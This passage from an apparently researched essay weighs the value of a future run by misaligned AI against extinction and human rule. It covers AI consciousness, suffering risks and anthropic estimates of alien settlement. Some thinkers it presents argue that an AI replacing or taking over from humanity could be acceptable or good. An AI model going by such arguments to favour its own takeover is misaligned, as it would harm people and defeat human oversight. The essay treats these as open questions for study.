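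The stranger reason is that if every civilisation followed the same plan, each would give up its planet and receive a new one inside somebody else's simulation, which seems better for everyone than a 10 per cent risk of extinction. Selfish civilisations could cheat by accepting a new planet and keeping the old one. The simulators could prevent this by testing whether the simulated people would hand over control in turn, and releasing only those who would. If one civilisation in ten passed, the simulators would need about ten attempts to find one. Christiano added that we can't rule out being in such a simulation ourselves, in which case we would be released only if we were willing to hand over control.

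A commenter objected that the simulators would have to predict how aliens would behave in a situation too large to simulate, which might be as hard as aligning an AI. Christiano thought that anyone able to rerun evolution could learn a lot from smaller tests. He also called the scheme hideously impractical, and offered it only to show that some unaligned AIs would be good successors. The scheme gives little reassurance about a takeover, because it favours civilisations that would share control with others, and an AI that took control by force would probably not qualify.

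Another reader thought the question was confused. If people are happy to give the universe to the simulated civilisation, the reader argued, they must expect it to share their values, and then it is aligned after all. This dispute is partly about the meaning of "aligned". Christiano calls an AI aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants. An assistant who buys apples, wrongly believing that the operator likes them, is aligned in this sense, while an AI that pursues its own aims and happens to do something wonderful is not. The reader was right that people can only judge a successor by their own values, so a good one must share some of them at a fairly general level. But it needn't share their tastes, just as people can value a stranger's love for his children without loving those children themselves.

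### Barnett's argument to utilitarians

Matthew Barnett's claim that AIs would learn human concepts from human data is part of a larger argument about total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total welfare, no matter whose it is. He asks why a total utilitarian should mind if the welfare belongs to AIs.

Aligning an AI means making its preferences resemble human ones. Barnett points out that this doesn't obviously add any welfare, since an AI in control would satisfy its preferences whether they were human-like or not. Some utilitarians count satisfying preferences as good in itself, and for them it may not matter whether the AI is conscious. Others count only experiences, so for them the argument also requires that unaligned AIs have experiences, which Barnett thinks they probably would. He compares an AI that wants a paperclip with a man who wants a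 luxury wristwatch. Neither object has much moral importance, but getting it can please whoever wanted it.

Barnett's next premise is that humans set a low standard. Besides giving little to charity, few people want to create happy beings for their own sake. The desire for children is weakening in much of the world, and Barnett thinks people most often bring other conscious creatures into existence to use them, as farmers do when they raise animals for meat. He knows of no country that has tried the radical measures a strict total utilitarian might recommend to increase births. Alignment might even reduce total welfare if it made about ten billion people extremely rich when the same resources could have supported a much larger population of AIs with less each.

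Barnett also sees little reason to expect more conscious minds under human control than under AI rule. If people owned the AI workers, whether those workers were conscious would depend mostly on which design was cheaper, and an AI ruler would face the same choice.

He concludes that, for a total utilitarian, the value of aligning AI is very uncertain and plausibly close to neutral. He still doesn't welcome a takeover, because he thinks alignment clearly matters to people alive now. He also notes that an asteroid that killed everyone would leave no civilisation behind, while an AI that did so would probably build one. If he is right that this civilisation would be worth about as much as a human one, a total utilitarian should think extinction from other causes far worse than AI takeover, unless another civilisation would have filled the empty space.

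### Would the AIs be conscious?

Barnett's main evidence that consciousness is common comes from octopuses. Many people think octopuses are conscious, although their last common ancestor with humans was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. Barnett reasons that if consciousness evolved separately in such different brains, sophisticated minds may tend to develop it. But octopuses and humans both have neurons and bodies to keep alive, and both evolved by natural selection, so the comparison is less informative about a mind that shares none of these features.

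The main scientific theories of consciousness differ on whether an AI successor could be conscious. According to global workspace theory, a state is conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised systems at once, so that memory, speech and planning can all use it. A computer program could do this. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's multiple drafts model, in which many streams of processing compete and no single place in the brain brings them together, also allows for conscious machines. Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues turned several theories of this kind into a checklist for assessing AI systems. In 2023 they judged that no existing system was a strong candidate for consciousness, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one that met their criteria. They developed the method further in 2025.

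Integrated information theory ties consciousness to the physical causes and effects within a system, so consciousness depends on the hardware rather than the program. Its supporters argue that an ordinary digital computer would have almost no consciousness even if it perfectly simulated a human brain. On this theory, a vast AI civilisation with its own art and politics could contain no welfare, though a different chip design could change that. The neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks consciousness may depend on being alive and having a metabolism to regulate. In 2025 he argued that AI is unlikely to become conscious on its current path, but that this would be more plausible for systems that were more like brains or living things.

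Experiments haven't decided between the theories of consciousness. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium, which includes supporters of rival theories, published brain recordings from 256 people looking at images, made to test predictions that both sides had agreed in advance. Some results contradicted global workspace theory and others contradicted integrated information theory. Even if one theory had clearly won, the evidence would have been about human brains, and we would still have to work out whether it applied to machines.

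Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect that a superintelligence would not have experiences. In *Are you saying machines will become conscious?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they guess that today's AIs are probably not conscious, though they become less certain every year. As an analogy, they point out that a human arm needs blood but a robot arm works without it. Similarly, a superintelligence would need an excellent model of itself to improve its own thinking, but they suspect that human self-awareness is only one way for a mind to have such a model. They regard this as a guess, and their argument that AI would kill everyone doesn't depend on it.

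Barnett and Soares therefore disagree about what consciousness is for. If it comes with any good self-model, an AI able to conquer the world would almost certainly have it. If evolution merely happened to produce it in animals, engineers and their AIs could leave it out. One commenter on Barnett's argument suggested that octopuses don't persuade people who think of intelligence as pure optimisation, because these people regard joy, curiosity and friendship as things that humans want and see no reason why the ability to get what one wants should require them.

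*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2024) assumes that an AI deserves moral consideration if there is a non-negligible probability that it is a moral patient. This rule is sensible for deciding how to treat an AI, because it is seriously wrong to be cruel to a being that might suffer, but it would be a poor way to value a civilisation. If there were a 5 per cent chance that the AIs were conscious, their happiness would add only 5 per cent of its full worth to the expected value of their future.

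Barnett imagines an opponent who is certain that humans are conscious but only 70 per cent sure that AIs would be, and who discounts the value of AIs accordingly. He replies that AIs might also be more conscious than humans, or hold more welfare for each unit of energy, which could make up the difference. At 70 per cent, AIs would need to hold only about 1.4 times as much welfare per unit of energy as humans.

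### Value by accident and value on purpose

Most of the value in Barnett's AI civilisation would come from AIs that want paperclips or profit and happen to enjoy getting them. Christiano doubted that such incidental value could amount to much. If an AI wanted to make some object that happened to be conscious and have pleasant experiences, he thought the total value would still be negligible, because nobody would be designing the objects for the quality of their experiences.

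Ryan Greenblatt made the same point in an exchange with Barnett. He expects the value that a given amount of computing can produce to vary enormously. For the same energy, a mind built to live as well as possible could be worth vastly more than one built to do accounts, which might have some mild satisfactions. Even two civilisations that both tried to create good experiences might disagree about which were best, and he thinks one could easily create only a hundredth as much value as the other, judged by the other's standards. He therefore expects almost all value to come from what people or AIs create deliberately.

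Greenblatt thinks humans would do a fair amount of this. Many would live long enough to reflect on their values, with advice from much more intelligent minds. He also expects the people who care most about using the universe well to obtain a large share of it. If they owned 10 per cent of the wealth and everyone else competed for status, they could buy most other resources cheaply, because status goods, such as land on Earth or the most attractive stars, use little computing power.

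A simple calculation shows how much depends on the worth of by-products. If a unit of resources used to create value on purpose is worth 1, and any other unit is worth *e* as a by-product, then a civilisation that uses a share *p* of its resources this way is worth *p* + (1 − *p*) × *e* per unit. The table assumes that *p* is 10 per cent in a human-led future, which ignores the trade that Greenblatt expects. It gives *m*, the value of the AI's future as a fraction of the value of the human one.

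| Share the AI uses to create value on purpose | *e* = 0.001 | *e* = 0.1 | *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| 1 per cent | 0.11 | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| 10 per cent | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 per cent | 1.99 | 1.47 | 1.09 |

If by-products are worth half as much as deliberate creations, it hardly matters who is in charge, and Barnett is roughly right. But if they are worth a thousandth as much, the value of the outcome depends almost entirely on whether the AI tries to create good lives.

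Barnett replied that Greenblatt was underrating selfishness. For a utilitarian, an AI giving itself intense pleasure is as good as it giving the same pleasure to someone else. An AI that pursued its own happiness would therefore be creating value on purpose, and would belong in the lower rows of the table. Greenblatt answered that selfish beings who don't want to create more beings are an inefficient source of welfare, since a few of them can enjoy only so much. He also doubted that AIs would care about their own experiences, because he expects current training methods to give them preferences about what happens in the world. Reinforcement learning rewards an AI for finishing tasks, which doesn't obviously teach it to seek pleasure.

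Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, used a simple model to explain why he thought AIs were less likely than humans to care about welfare in general. In the model, there are a million possible sets of values compatible with human moral concepts, and humans hold a thousand of them. Each of those thousand, such as utilitarianism, gets a thousandth of the resources in a human-led future. An AI's values are drawn at random from the full million, so utilitarianism would get, on average, only a millionth of the resources in an AI-led future. The same reasoning applies to any other values that some humans already hold, so people with those values should be wary of a new draw.

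Barnett objected that the next generation of humans is also a fresh draw from the possible values. Hardly anyone was a utilitarian 500 years ago, yet people don't usually regard their grandchildren as a threat to the value of the future. He also thought that many kinds of mind might come to want good experiences to exist, because the idea is simple, as different civilisations might all build pyramids. Shah replied that he shares much more background with future humans than with an AI, and that humans probably arrive at utilitarianism partly because they feel pleasure, pain and empathy. Whether AIs are conscious therefore matters here, since an AI that never felt pain would have learned that pain is bad only by reading about it.

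These considerations seem to favour a fairly low *m*, because several conditions must all hold. The AIs must be conscious or want others to be, their welfare must be positive, and the quality of their lives must be one of their aims. In *Eric Neyman's Shortform*, Neyman asked fellow alignment researchers whether a misaligned AI's world "rounds to zero". One person who replied guessed that human control would achieve about two thirds of the value that he himself would achieve with the resources, and AI control about a ninth. These guesses imply an *m* of about 0.17 before any trade with other civilisations, though he said he was incredibly unconfident in the numbers.

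### People who welcome successors

Some thinkers regard the replacement of humanity by machines as good, or at least acceptable. In a 1988 book, Hans Moravec argued that humanity's machine descendants would inherit its culture, as biological children do, and could then develop it without the limits of human bodies. On this view, humanity's value lies mostly in what it has learned, which can pass to descendants who share none of its genes. Moravec thought that people, like parents, should give the machines every advantage and step aside when people had nothing more to contribute.

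Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks succession by AI is inevitable. He argued in a 2025 interview that no single authority speaks for humanity, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will in time gain resources and power. He suggested that people could choose to see the new minds as their offspring and be proud of them. Unlike Moravec's hopes for an orderly inheritance, this argument would apply to a takeover, because it doesn't require anyone to choose the successors. But even if the most intelligent beings do gain power, they may not use it for anything worthwhile.

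The philosopher Derek Shiller argued in 2017 that people might have a duty to let artificial beings replace them. He reasoned that people have a strong moral reason to give future generations a much better world if they can do so at comparatively little sacrifice to themselves. He thought they might soon be able to create artificial beings with whatever traits they choose, including a greater capacity for good lives. They should then arrange for humanity to die out, so that these beings can use the planet's resources. Someone could accept all of Shiller's reasoning and still consider an AI takeover a disaster, because nobody would choose the AIs' traits and the takeover might kill billions of people.

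Bernard Williams had already rejected the kind of impartiality that Shiller's argument needs. He imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude, after a fair assessment, that the universe would be better without humans. Williams thought that a person who helped them because their assessment was correct would have misunderstood what is at stake, and that the proper question to ask him is which side he is on. Shiller's supporters can answer that people have made the same appeal to loyalty on behalf of nations and races. Williams thought loyalty to humanity was different, partly because concern for other creatures is itself a human concern, and there is no cosmic point of view from which to correct it.

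Christiano's criticism was more practical. He warned that companies will soon be able to make AIs that are very good at evoking sympathy, whatever they are like inside. People could end up defending an AI with the aims of a soft-drink corporation because it seemed more human than other people did, and anyone who objected would look like a moral monster. He thought people were equally likely to deny sympathy to AIs that deserved it, since humans have often treated other creatures this way. He proposed studying what kind of AI people are building before deciding how much of the universe it should have.

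He also argued that an AI that would probably be a good successor is still a worse choice than an aligned AI, because people who keep control can think for longer and hand over later if that still seems right. A piece in Forethought's newsletter likewise presents a deliberate handover to AIs as a goal, and its main concern is handing over to the wrong kind. Barnett didn't accept that waiting is neutral. He argued that everyone now alive will die and be replaced by the next generation in any case, so keeping human options open favours human values over others. Greenblatt noted that keeping the option is worthwhile only if whoever controls the resources would choose well.

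One reader of Christiano's essay took a more favourable view than any of these writers. The reader thought that being converted into paperclips was no worse than dying in other ways, and that civilisation would at least have left a permanent mark on the universe. Christiano replied that few people agree and that the question is one of degree. He argued that even if a universe of paperclips were halfway between extinction and a flourishing future, preventing it would still be nearly as important.

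### How the AI's world could be worse than nothing

Conscious AIs could also have bad lives. In a discussion of *Intro to caring about AI alignment as an EA cause*, one commenter warned that nothing ensures conscious beings will do good things, even for other conscious machines. Another replied that people have no such assurance about any future, and that vast numbers of conscious unaligned AIs could very plausibly create a wonderful future.

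In a 2017 paper, Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor discuss suffering risks, meaning risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. They note that all vertebrates probably feel pain, which suggests that pain is an efficient way to guide behaviour. A superintelligence would need workers, such as robots or programs, to carry out parts of its plans. If the most efficient workable design for a worker included pain, an AI indifferent to suffering would have no reason to choose another. Humans developed empathy partly because they depended on one another, but a superintelligence with no rivals would depend on nobody. Sotala and Gloor therefore think that an indifferent AI could cause far more suffering than an advanced human civilisation, whose members would have some interest in preventing it.

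The amount of suffering in an AI civilisation depends on how simple a process can be and still suffer. Sotala and Gloor use the term "suffering subroutines" for parts of a larger program that suffer while doing their jobs. If even simple learning algorithms can suffer, an AI that ran trillions of them would cause enormous misery without noticing. If suffering requires a particular, complicated self-model, few of the AI's subsystems could suffer.

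Intelligent AI workers might not need pain. A commenter on Barnett's argument observed that pain is a crude motivator, useful to a creature that can't foresee the consequences of its actions, and that even people who work very hard towards a goal mostly avoid pain. The commenter was less optimistic about fear and stress, which might be useful to intelligent minds. The commenter also thought that AIs would spend far more time producing than consuming. If so, the welfare of the AI civilisation would depend largely on what its work felt like, and much less on the pleasure of acquiring paperclips.

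People who think that accidental value is tiny have reason to say the same of accidental suffering. One person who replied to Neyman along these lines guessed that the worst use of resources might be about five times as bad as the best use is good. However, he saw no strong reason to expect an AI to aim for the worst use, and he thought suffering produced as a side effect mattered much less. He concluded that AI control would be considerably better than nobody ever using the resources of other galaxies, though he thought the possibility of aliens changed the comparison. Another person in the thread thought the expected value of a misaligned AI was negative, partly because he gives some weight to ethical views that focus on suffering.

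Small accidental effects matter more when the alternative is extinction. Suppose that side effects put *m* at −0.001. This is almost the same as 0 when compared with a good human-led future worth 1. But if extinction left space empty, its value would be exactly 0, and an AI that spread across billions of galaxies would be worse than extinction by more than all the suffering in Earth's history. Whether *m* is positive or negative can therefore determine which outcome is worse, even if its size is negligible compared with what humanity might have achieved.

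Whether such a civilisation is good or bad also depends on how much weight suffering has relative to happiness. Suppose the AI's minds spend 90 per cent of their time in mild contentment and 10 per cent in equally mild suffering. If the two count equally, each unit of time is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the civilisation is a good thing. If suffering counts ten times as much, each unit is worth 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. The civilisation is worse than an empty universe whenever suffering has more than nine times the weight of happiness. This calculation leaves out any other civilisation that might have used the space instead, which could also contain suffering.

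A strongly suffering-focused view doesn't favour human rule either. Sotala and Gloor note that people might build an AI that cares only about humans, which would be as indifferent to other minds as a misaligned one. Bradley and Saad show how well-meaning people could mistreat AIs while making them safe. In their example, a company builds an emulation called Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. The company repeatedly tricks her into thinking she has escaped, and when she makes a choice it dislikes, it erases her memory, adjusts her mind and starts again. Bradley and Saad expect companies to be able to copy such minds cheaply and sell their labour, so millions could be mistreated in the same way.

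Someone who cares only about preventing suffering would therefore rank extinction above both a takeover and most human-led futures, and would prefer humans to an AI only if humans were likely to cause less suffering. Sotala gives suffering great weight but cares about other things too, and he wrote that he would be happy with an unaligned AI as long as it didn't create much more suffering in the universe. By that standard, an AI that made paperclips with machines that felt nothing would be acceptable, while one that used conscious workers might not be.

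## Who would use the reachable universe if humans died out?

The inherited share, *s*, depends on whether a later species from Earth or an alien civilisation would settle the space that humans might have settled, and how much of it they would take. Estimates of the share that aliens alone would take range from almost nothing to more than 80 per cent. Some of this spread comes from gaps in our knowledge of astronomy and biology, but much of it comes from a philosophical disagreement about whether our own existence is evidence that life is common.

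### Another species on Earth

The biosphere, or at least its land plants, should last another 1.0 to 1.9 billion years before heat or a shortage of carbon dioxide kills it, according to models cited in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024). Animals appeared more than 540 million years ago, so at its previous pace evolution would have time to go from simple animals to a technological species at least once more.

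The best-known reason to doubt that this would happen is the "hard-steps" argument, which the physicist Brandon Carter published in 1983. Humans appeared about 5 billion years after the Earth formed, roughly halfway through the Sun's 10-billion-year life. Carter asked how long intelligent life typically takes to evolve on a planet like ours, given that the pace of evolution has no obvious connection to the lifetime of a star. If it took much less than 10 billion years, we should expect to find ourselves on a much younger Earth. If it took about 10 billion years, the match with the Sun's lifetime would be a coincidence. If it took far longer, most planets would run out of time, and the few that produced observers would mostly do so late. Carter thought the last possibility best explained our position, and concluded that intelligent life is very rare.

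Carter suggested that evolution has to pass through one or more hard steps, which take much longer on average than the time available. His *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) calls such a step "against the odds within the allowed time". The chance of completing *n* hard steps within a time *t* is roughly proportional to *t*<sup>*n*</sup>. On the rare planets that succeed, the last step comes, on average, a fraction *n*/(*n* + 1) of the way through the habitable period, which is halfway for one step and 83 per cent of the way for five. Carter had assumed that life could continue until the Sun left its stable phase. Scientists now expect Earth to become uninhabitable sooner, which means humans appeared about 70 to 80 per cent of the way through the habitable period. That fits several hard steps better than one or two. The most popular candidates are the origin of life, photosynthesis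 that produces oxygen, complex cells, multicellular animals, and *Homo sapiens*.

This argument gives less reason for pessimism about an Earth without humans than about other planets. If the catastrophe left complex animals alive, evolution would have to repeat only the last of the five steps. If that step takes *T* billion years on average, and the Earth has 1 billion years left, the chance that it happens again is 1 − e<sup>−1/*T*</sup>. This is 63 per cent if *T* is 1, 10 per cent if *T* is 10, and 1 per cent if *T* is 100.

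Mills and colleagues doubt that there were any hard steps. The main evidence that a step was improbable is that it seems to have happened only once, and they offer other explanations for that. One is that the step might have happened several times, with only one lineage surviving. Their example is *Paulinella*, an amoeba that acquired its own photosynthetic structures 90 to 140 million years ago, independently of the ancestors of plants. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had lived a billion years ago and died out, nobody today could tell that photosynthesis had entered complex cells more than once.

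The first lineage to take a step might also have prevented others from following. Early photosynthetic microbes, for example, filled the air with oxygen, which destroyed the conditions in which life had begun. Finally, Mills and colleagues propose that each step may have had to wait until the Earth's surface became suitable for it, which would explain why humans appeared late. They say they have produced a testable alternative to Carter's argument but haven't refuted it.

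On their account, human intelligence may be less unusual than it seems. Crows and octopuses use tools, and wolves and monkeys follow another animal's gaze. Human-like intelligence may have evolved several times among our close relatives, and our species may then have driven rivals such as the Neanderthals to extinction. If competition from humans keeps other species from evolving similar intelligence, human extinction would remove that obstacle.

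Animals lived for more than half a billion years without humans to compete with, and as far as anyone knows none built a civilisation in that time, although Mills and colleagues note that the traces of a very old one might be hard to recognise. The last step is therefore probably not quick. But we can't tell from this record whether *T* is 1 or 100, because people could only ask the question on a planet where the step had already happened at least once.

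A late start would do little to reduce the space a new species could settle. The expansion of the universe steadily shrinks the region that a civilisation can reach. In calculations that Lukas Finnveden published in 2019, probes travelling at 80 per cent of the speed of light would reach only 15 per cent as much volume if they left 10 billion years from now instead of today. That is a loss of about 17 per cent per billion years. At that rate, a species that took 500 million years to replace us could still reach about 90 per cent of what humans could have reached, if nobody else got there first.

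### The Fermi observation

Aliens would have to take every step towards a spacefaring civilisation themselves, but they have had far more places to do it. The observable universe contains about 10<sup>22</sup> stars. Most estimates suggest that a civilisation could settle the whole Milky Way in around 10 million years. The galaxy is about 10 billion years old, so even one early civilisation that wanted to settle it would have had plenty of time. Yet nobody has found any sign of aliens, a puzzle the physicist Enrico Fermi raised in 1950 when he asked his colleagues at Los Alamos where everybody was. A survey of 100,000 galaxies found none in which a civilisation was using more than 85 per cent of the starlight.

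In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) call this apparent lifelessness the Fermi observation and argue that it shouldn't surprise anyone. The surprise usually comes from the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying seven factors, such as the rate at which stars form and the fraction of habitable planets on which life begins. People normally use a single best guess for each factor and often get a large number. Sandberg and colleagues object that some of these factors are uncertain by many orders of magnitude.

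They show the effect with a simplified example. Suppose nine factors multiply to give the chance that a star has a civilisation, and each factor is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.2. Using the average of 0.1 for each gives a chance of one in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none is about 4 × 10<sup>−44</sup>. But drawing each factor at random from its range leaves the galaxy empty 21 per cent of the time, because a few low draws can make civilisations extremely rare.

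For their real estimate, Sandberg and colleagues gave each factor a range that reflects current scientific knowledge. The rate at which life begins is by far the most uncertain, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. Before considering the lack of visible aliens, they found a 52 per cent chance that humans are alone in the galaxy and a 38 per cent chance that they are alone in the observable universe. These figures hardly change after accounting for radio searches that found nothing around nearby stars, but they rise to 99.6 and 85 per cent given that nobody seems to have settled our part of the galaxy.

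These results suggest a low *s*, but Sandberg and colleagues estimate only how many civilisations exist now. The inherited share also depends on those that will appear over the next tens of billions of years. Even if nobody else exists today, later civilisations could still fill the universe before the galaxies drift out of reach. The estimate also depends on drawing no conclusion from the fact that life arose here, a choice that other researchers dispute.

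### Whether our own existence is evidence

It seems we should count our own existence as evidence that life is common, because life is more likely to arise on any particular planet if it is common than if it is rare. But in a large enough universe, life will arise somewhere even if it is extremely rare, and everyone alive to think about it will find that it arose on their planet. Philosophers call the study of such problems anthropics, and have two main rules for dealing with them.

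Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), people should reason as if they were randomly picked from all the observers who actually exist, or from a chosen group of them called a reference class. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), they should reason as if they were randomly picked from all the observers who might have existed, which makes a possible world more probable the more observers like them it contains.

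Suppose a fair coin decides how many civilisations there are. Heads means 1 and tails means 100, all with exactly the same experiences as ours. Under SSA, our existence is no evidence about the coin, since somebody would have had these experiences either way, so the chance of tails stays at 50 per cent. Under SIA, tails is 100 times as likely as heads, because it contains 100 times as many civilisations with our experiences, so its probability is about 99 per cent.

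SIA has some intuitive support. If the coin were tossed afresh for many universes, about 99 per cent of observers would live in universes where it landed tails, so those who bet on tails would usually win. The standard objection, due to Nick Bostrom, is that SIA leads to absurd confidence. Given two cosmological theories, a philosopher could conclude without any experiment that the one that predicts a trillion times as many observers is almost certainly true.

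SSA has the opposite problem, because its answer depends on which civilisations belong to the reference class, and there is no agreed way to choose them. Suppose the 99 extra civilisations are so unlike ours that we know we are not one of them. SIA then gives no reason to favour tails, since there is only one civilisation like ours whichever way the coin lands. But under SSA, with every civilisation in the reference class, we would have had only a 1 per cent chance of being the civilisation we are if the coin landed tails, so the probability of heads rises to 99 per cent. If the reference class contains only civilisations like ours, the probability of heads remains 50 per cent.

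A third approach changes how people make decisions without changing their beliefs. Under causal decision theory, people should consider only what their actions cause. Under evidential decision theory, they should also consider what their choices imply about similar agents elsewhere. If there are 100 exact copies of our civilisation and we decide to spend more on preventing pandemics, we learn that the other 99 have decided the same. A total utilitarian who accepts evidential decision theory would still believe that heads and tails are equally likely. But her decision affects 100 times as much welfare if the coin landed tails, so she should give that case 99 per cent of the weight when she chooses, the same figure as under SIA. Stuart Armstrong's anthropic decision theory has the same effect.

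### Finnveden's estimate

In his work on alien life, Finnveden applies this reasoning to the Fermi observation. He introduces it with three hypotheses about how often a star gives rise to a civilisation.

- If there is one civilisation for every 10<sup>10</sup> stars, the observable universe contains about 10<sup>12</sup> of them. At least one would almost certainly have reached the Milky Way by now, so this hypothesis is almost certainly false.
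- If there is one for every 10<sup>20</sup> stars, the observable universe contains about 100, and it isn't very surprising that none has arrived yet.
- If there is one for every 10<sup>30</sup> stars, we are almost certainly alone.

The Fermi observation barely helps to distinguish between the last two hypotheses, that there is one civilisation per 10<sup>20</sup> stars and that there is one per 10<sup>30</sup>. The self-indication assumption (SIA) strongly favours the first of these. In a universe much larger than the part we can see, it implies 10<sup>10</sup> times as many civilisations like ours, so SIA makes it 10<sup>10</sup> times as probable as the other, unless there was a very strong reason to doubt it beforehand. Anyone who accepts evidential decision theory and total utilitarianism should act as if this were so, even if they reject SIA.

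The full calculation works in the same way. Let *f* be the chance that a given Earth-like planet eventually produces a civilisation that sends probes to other galaxies. Finnveden estimated how many such planets were old enough and close enough for their probes to have reached us by now. He assumed that probes travel at 80 per cent of the speed of light and stop now and then to speed up again, and that civilisations usually take about as long to appear as ours did. The number of planets, *N*, came to about 1.74 × 10<sup>16</sup>. The chance that none of them sent probes is about e<sup>−*fN*</sup>. SIA multiplies the weight of each possible value of *f* by *f* itself, since more civilisations mean more observers like us. The combined weight is

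*f* × e<sup>−*fN*</sup>

The weight is largest when *f* equals 1/*N*, or about 6 × 10<sup>−17</sup>, where we should expect one alien civilisation to have reached us already. A value ten times higher has about 800 times less weight, and a value ten times lower has about four times less. This suggests a universe about as crowded as it could be without our having noticed. Finnveden's initial guesses about how often life begins hardly affect this estimate, as long as they leave a reasonable chance that *f* is near 1/*N*.

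The argument needs one further assumption, because SIA counts observers like us and not aliens in general. Finnveden reasons that before we take our existence into account, we have no reason to think our path to civilisation is special, so if civilisations are ten times as common overall, ours should be ten times as common too. One reader pointed out that without this assumption, SIA is compatible with a theory on which only planets almost exactly like the Earth have life but always have it. Such theories are complicated enough to seem unlikely from the start, so they may not change the result much.

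Finnveden then simulated how civilisations would spread. He represented about 400 billion galaxies by 100,000 points and ran the simulation from the Big Bang until the universe was about 60 billion years old, when few new planets would be forming. Each civilisation spread outwards at 80 per cent of the speed of light and kept whatever it reached first. On average, other civilisations had already settled 95 per cent of the reachable universe when probes from Earth arrived. Of the remaining 5 per cent, they would eventually have reached about 70 per cent without humans, and about 30 per cent would have stayed empty. The last two figures are rounded ones from Finnveden's summary, and his main run gave 64 and 36 per cent.

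The inherited share in this model is therefore between 0.64 and 0.7 rather than 0.95, because space that others had already taken would never have belonged to an Earth-based civilisation and so could not be inherited from us. But with so much space already taken, everything at stake there, whether humans or an AI settle it, is about a twentieth of what it would be if we had the region to ourselves.

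The 36 per cent that would stay empty is an average over universes that differ in how crowded they are. At the middle value of *f*, probes from Earth would arrive first at only 0.5 per cent of the space they could reach, and others would come to nearly all of that anyway. In emptier universes, Earth would get far more, and others would leave much of it unused. These cases have a large effect on the average share because Earth gets so much in them.

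The speed of the probes makes no difference as long as they can keep reaccelerating. If all civilisations travelled ten times as fast, probes from a thousand times as many planets could have reached us. The absence of visitors would then imply that civilisations are a thousand times rarer, but each could reach a thousand times as much space, so the two effects cancel. The timing of life matters more. The inherited share fell to 49 per cent when Finnveden assumed that habitable planets formed early and civilisations evolve quickly, because our arriving so late without seeing others would then be stronger evidence that civilisations are rare. It rose to 81 per cent when he assumed that planets formed late and civilisations evolve slowly.

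In a later reply to a comment, Finnveden said he had low confidence in his exact distribution for *f* but was much more willing to believe that aliens would occupy 30 to 95 per cent of the space in our absence. His main remaining doubts were whether travel between galaxies is possible and whether life became much more common quite suddenly in the recent past, perhaps because fewer gamma-ray bursts were sterilising planets.

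The first doubt matters because Finnveden deliberately leaves out the possibility that almost no civilisation ever expands. SIA makes this more probable, as Katja Grace has argued, because a universe where civilisations stay in their own solar systems can be full of observers without any of them having visited us. If nobody can leave their solar system, a misaligned AI couldn't either, and *s* would hardly matter to the ranking.

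### Would aliens set a deadline?

The economist Robin Hanson and three colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2021 without relying on SIA. They started from the puzzle of why humans appeared so early. Many red dwarfs (small, dim stars) will burn for trillions of years. If there are *n* hard steps, a planet that stays habitable for 50 billion years is about 10<sup>*n*</sup> times as likely to produce intelligent life as one that stays habitable for 5 billion. With three steps, it is about a thousand times as likely. If planets around long-lived stars can support life, nearly all civilisations should arise long after ours.

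"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" explains why humans appeared so early in the universe's history by proposing that the universe will soon be full. It calls civilisations "grabby" if they expand fast, visibly change the space they take and prevent new civilisations from evolving there. If grabby civilisations will settle most of the universe within the next several billion years, new civilisations have to evolve before then, so it isn't surprising that humans appeared so early. On this view, grabby civilisations are already expanding and would take much of the space humans left.

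S. Jay Olson and Toby Ord used SIA in work from the same year and also found that expanding civilisations are probably common. But their model implies that civilisations like ours are less likely to expand than we would otherwise think. If someone starts out thinking it equally likely that all such civilisations expand or that only 1 per cent do, SIA makes the second possibility 100 times as likely as the first. This is because expanding civilisations prevent others like us from arising, so a universe with few of them has room for more observers in our position.

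Tristan Cook's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2022) compares these approaches in a single model. The model has eight uncertain quantities, including the number and difficulty of the hard steps, the longest time any planet stays habitable, and the fraction of civilisations that become grabby. Cook ran it with three sets of initial beliefs about how many hard steps there are, then updated on our date of arrival, the age and remaining lifetime of the Earth, and the absence of visible aliens. The table gives the resulting weight on there being no other grabby civilisation in a volume the size of the observable universe. The first three rows are probabilities, and the last two are the weights people should use in decisions if they count the choices of their exact copies.

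| Approach | Few hard steps | Middle | Many hard steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| SSA, reference class of civilisations that haven't expanded | 64% | 85% | 92% |
| SSA, reference class of all observers | 68% | 89% | 95% |
| Decisions of a total utilitarian | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Decisions of an average utilitarian | 70% | 89% | 94% |

The choice of anthropic rule matters far more than the number of hard steps. Moving from few to many hard steps under SSA changes the estimated chance that we are alone by less than 30 percentage points, while moving from SSA to SIA changes the conclusion from "probably alone" to "almost certainly not alone". An average utilitarian, who thinks the best outcome is the one with the highest average welfare, gives more weight to an emptier universe because humans could affect the average much more there.

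One example of a crowded universe is the simulated world that best fitted our observations out of a million random draws from the model. In it, about 7,000 grabby civilisations appear in each volume the size of the observable universe, and they already control about 22 per cent of that volume. We would typically have to wait another 1.5 billion years to see the nearest one. A civilisation from Earth would end up with about 0.1 per cent of the region it could have reached if there were no others.

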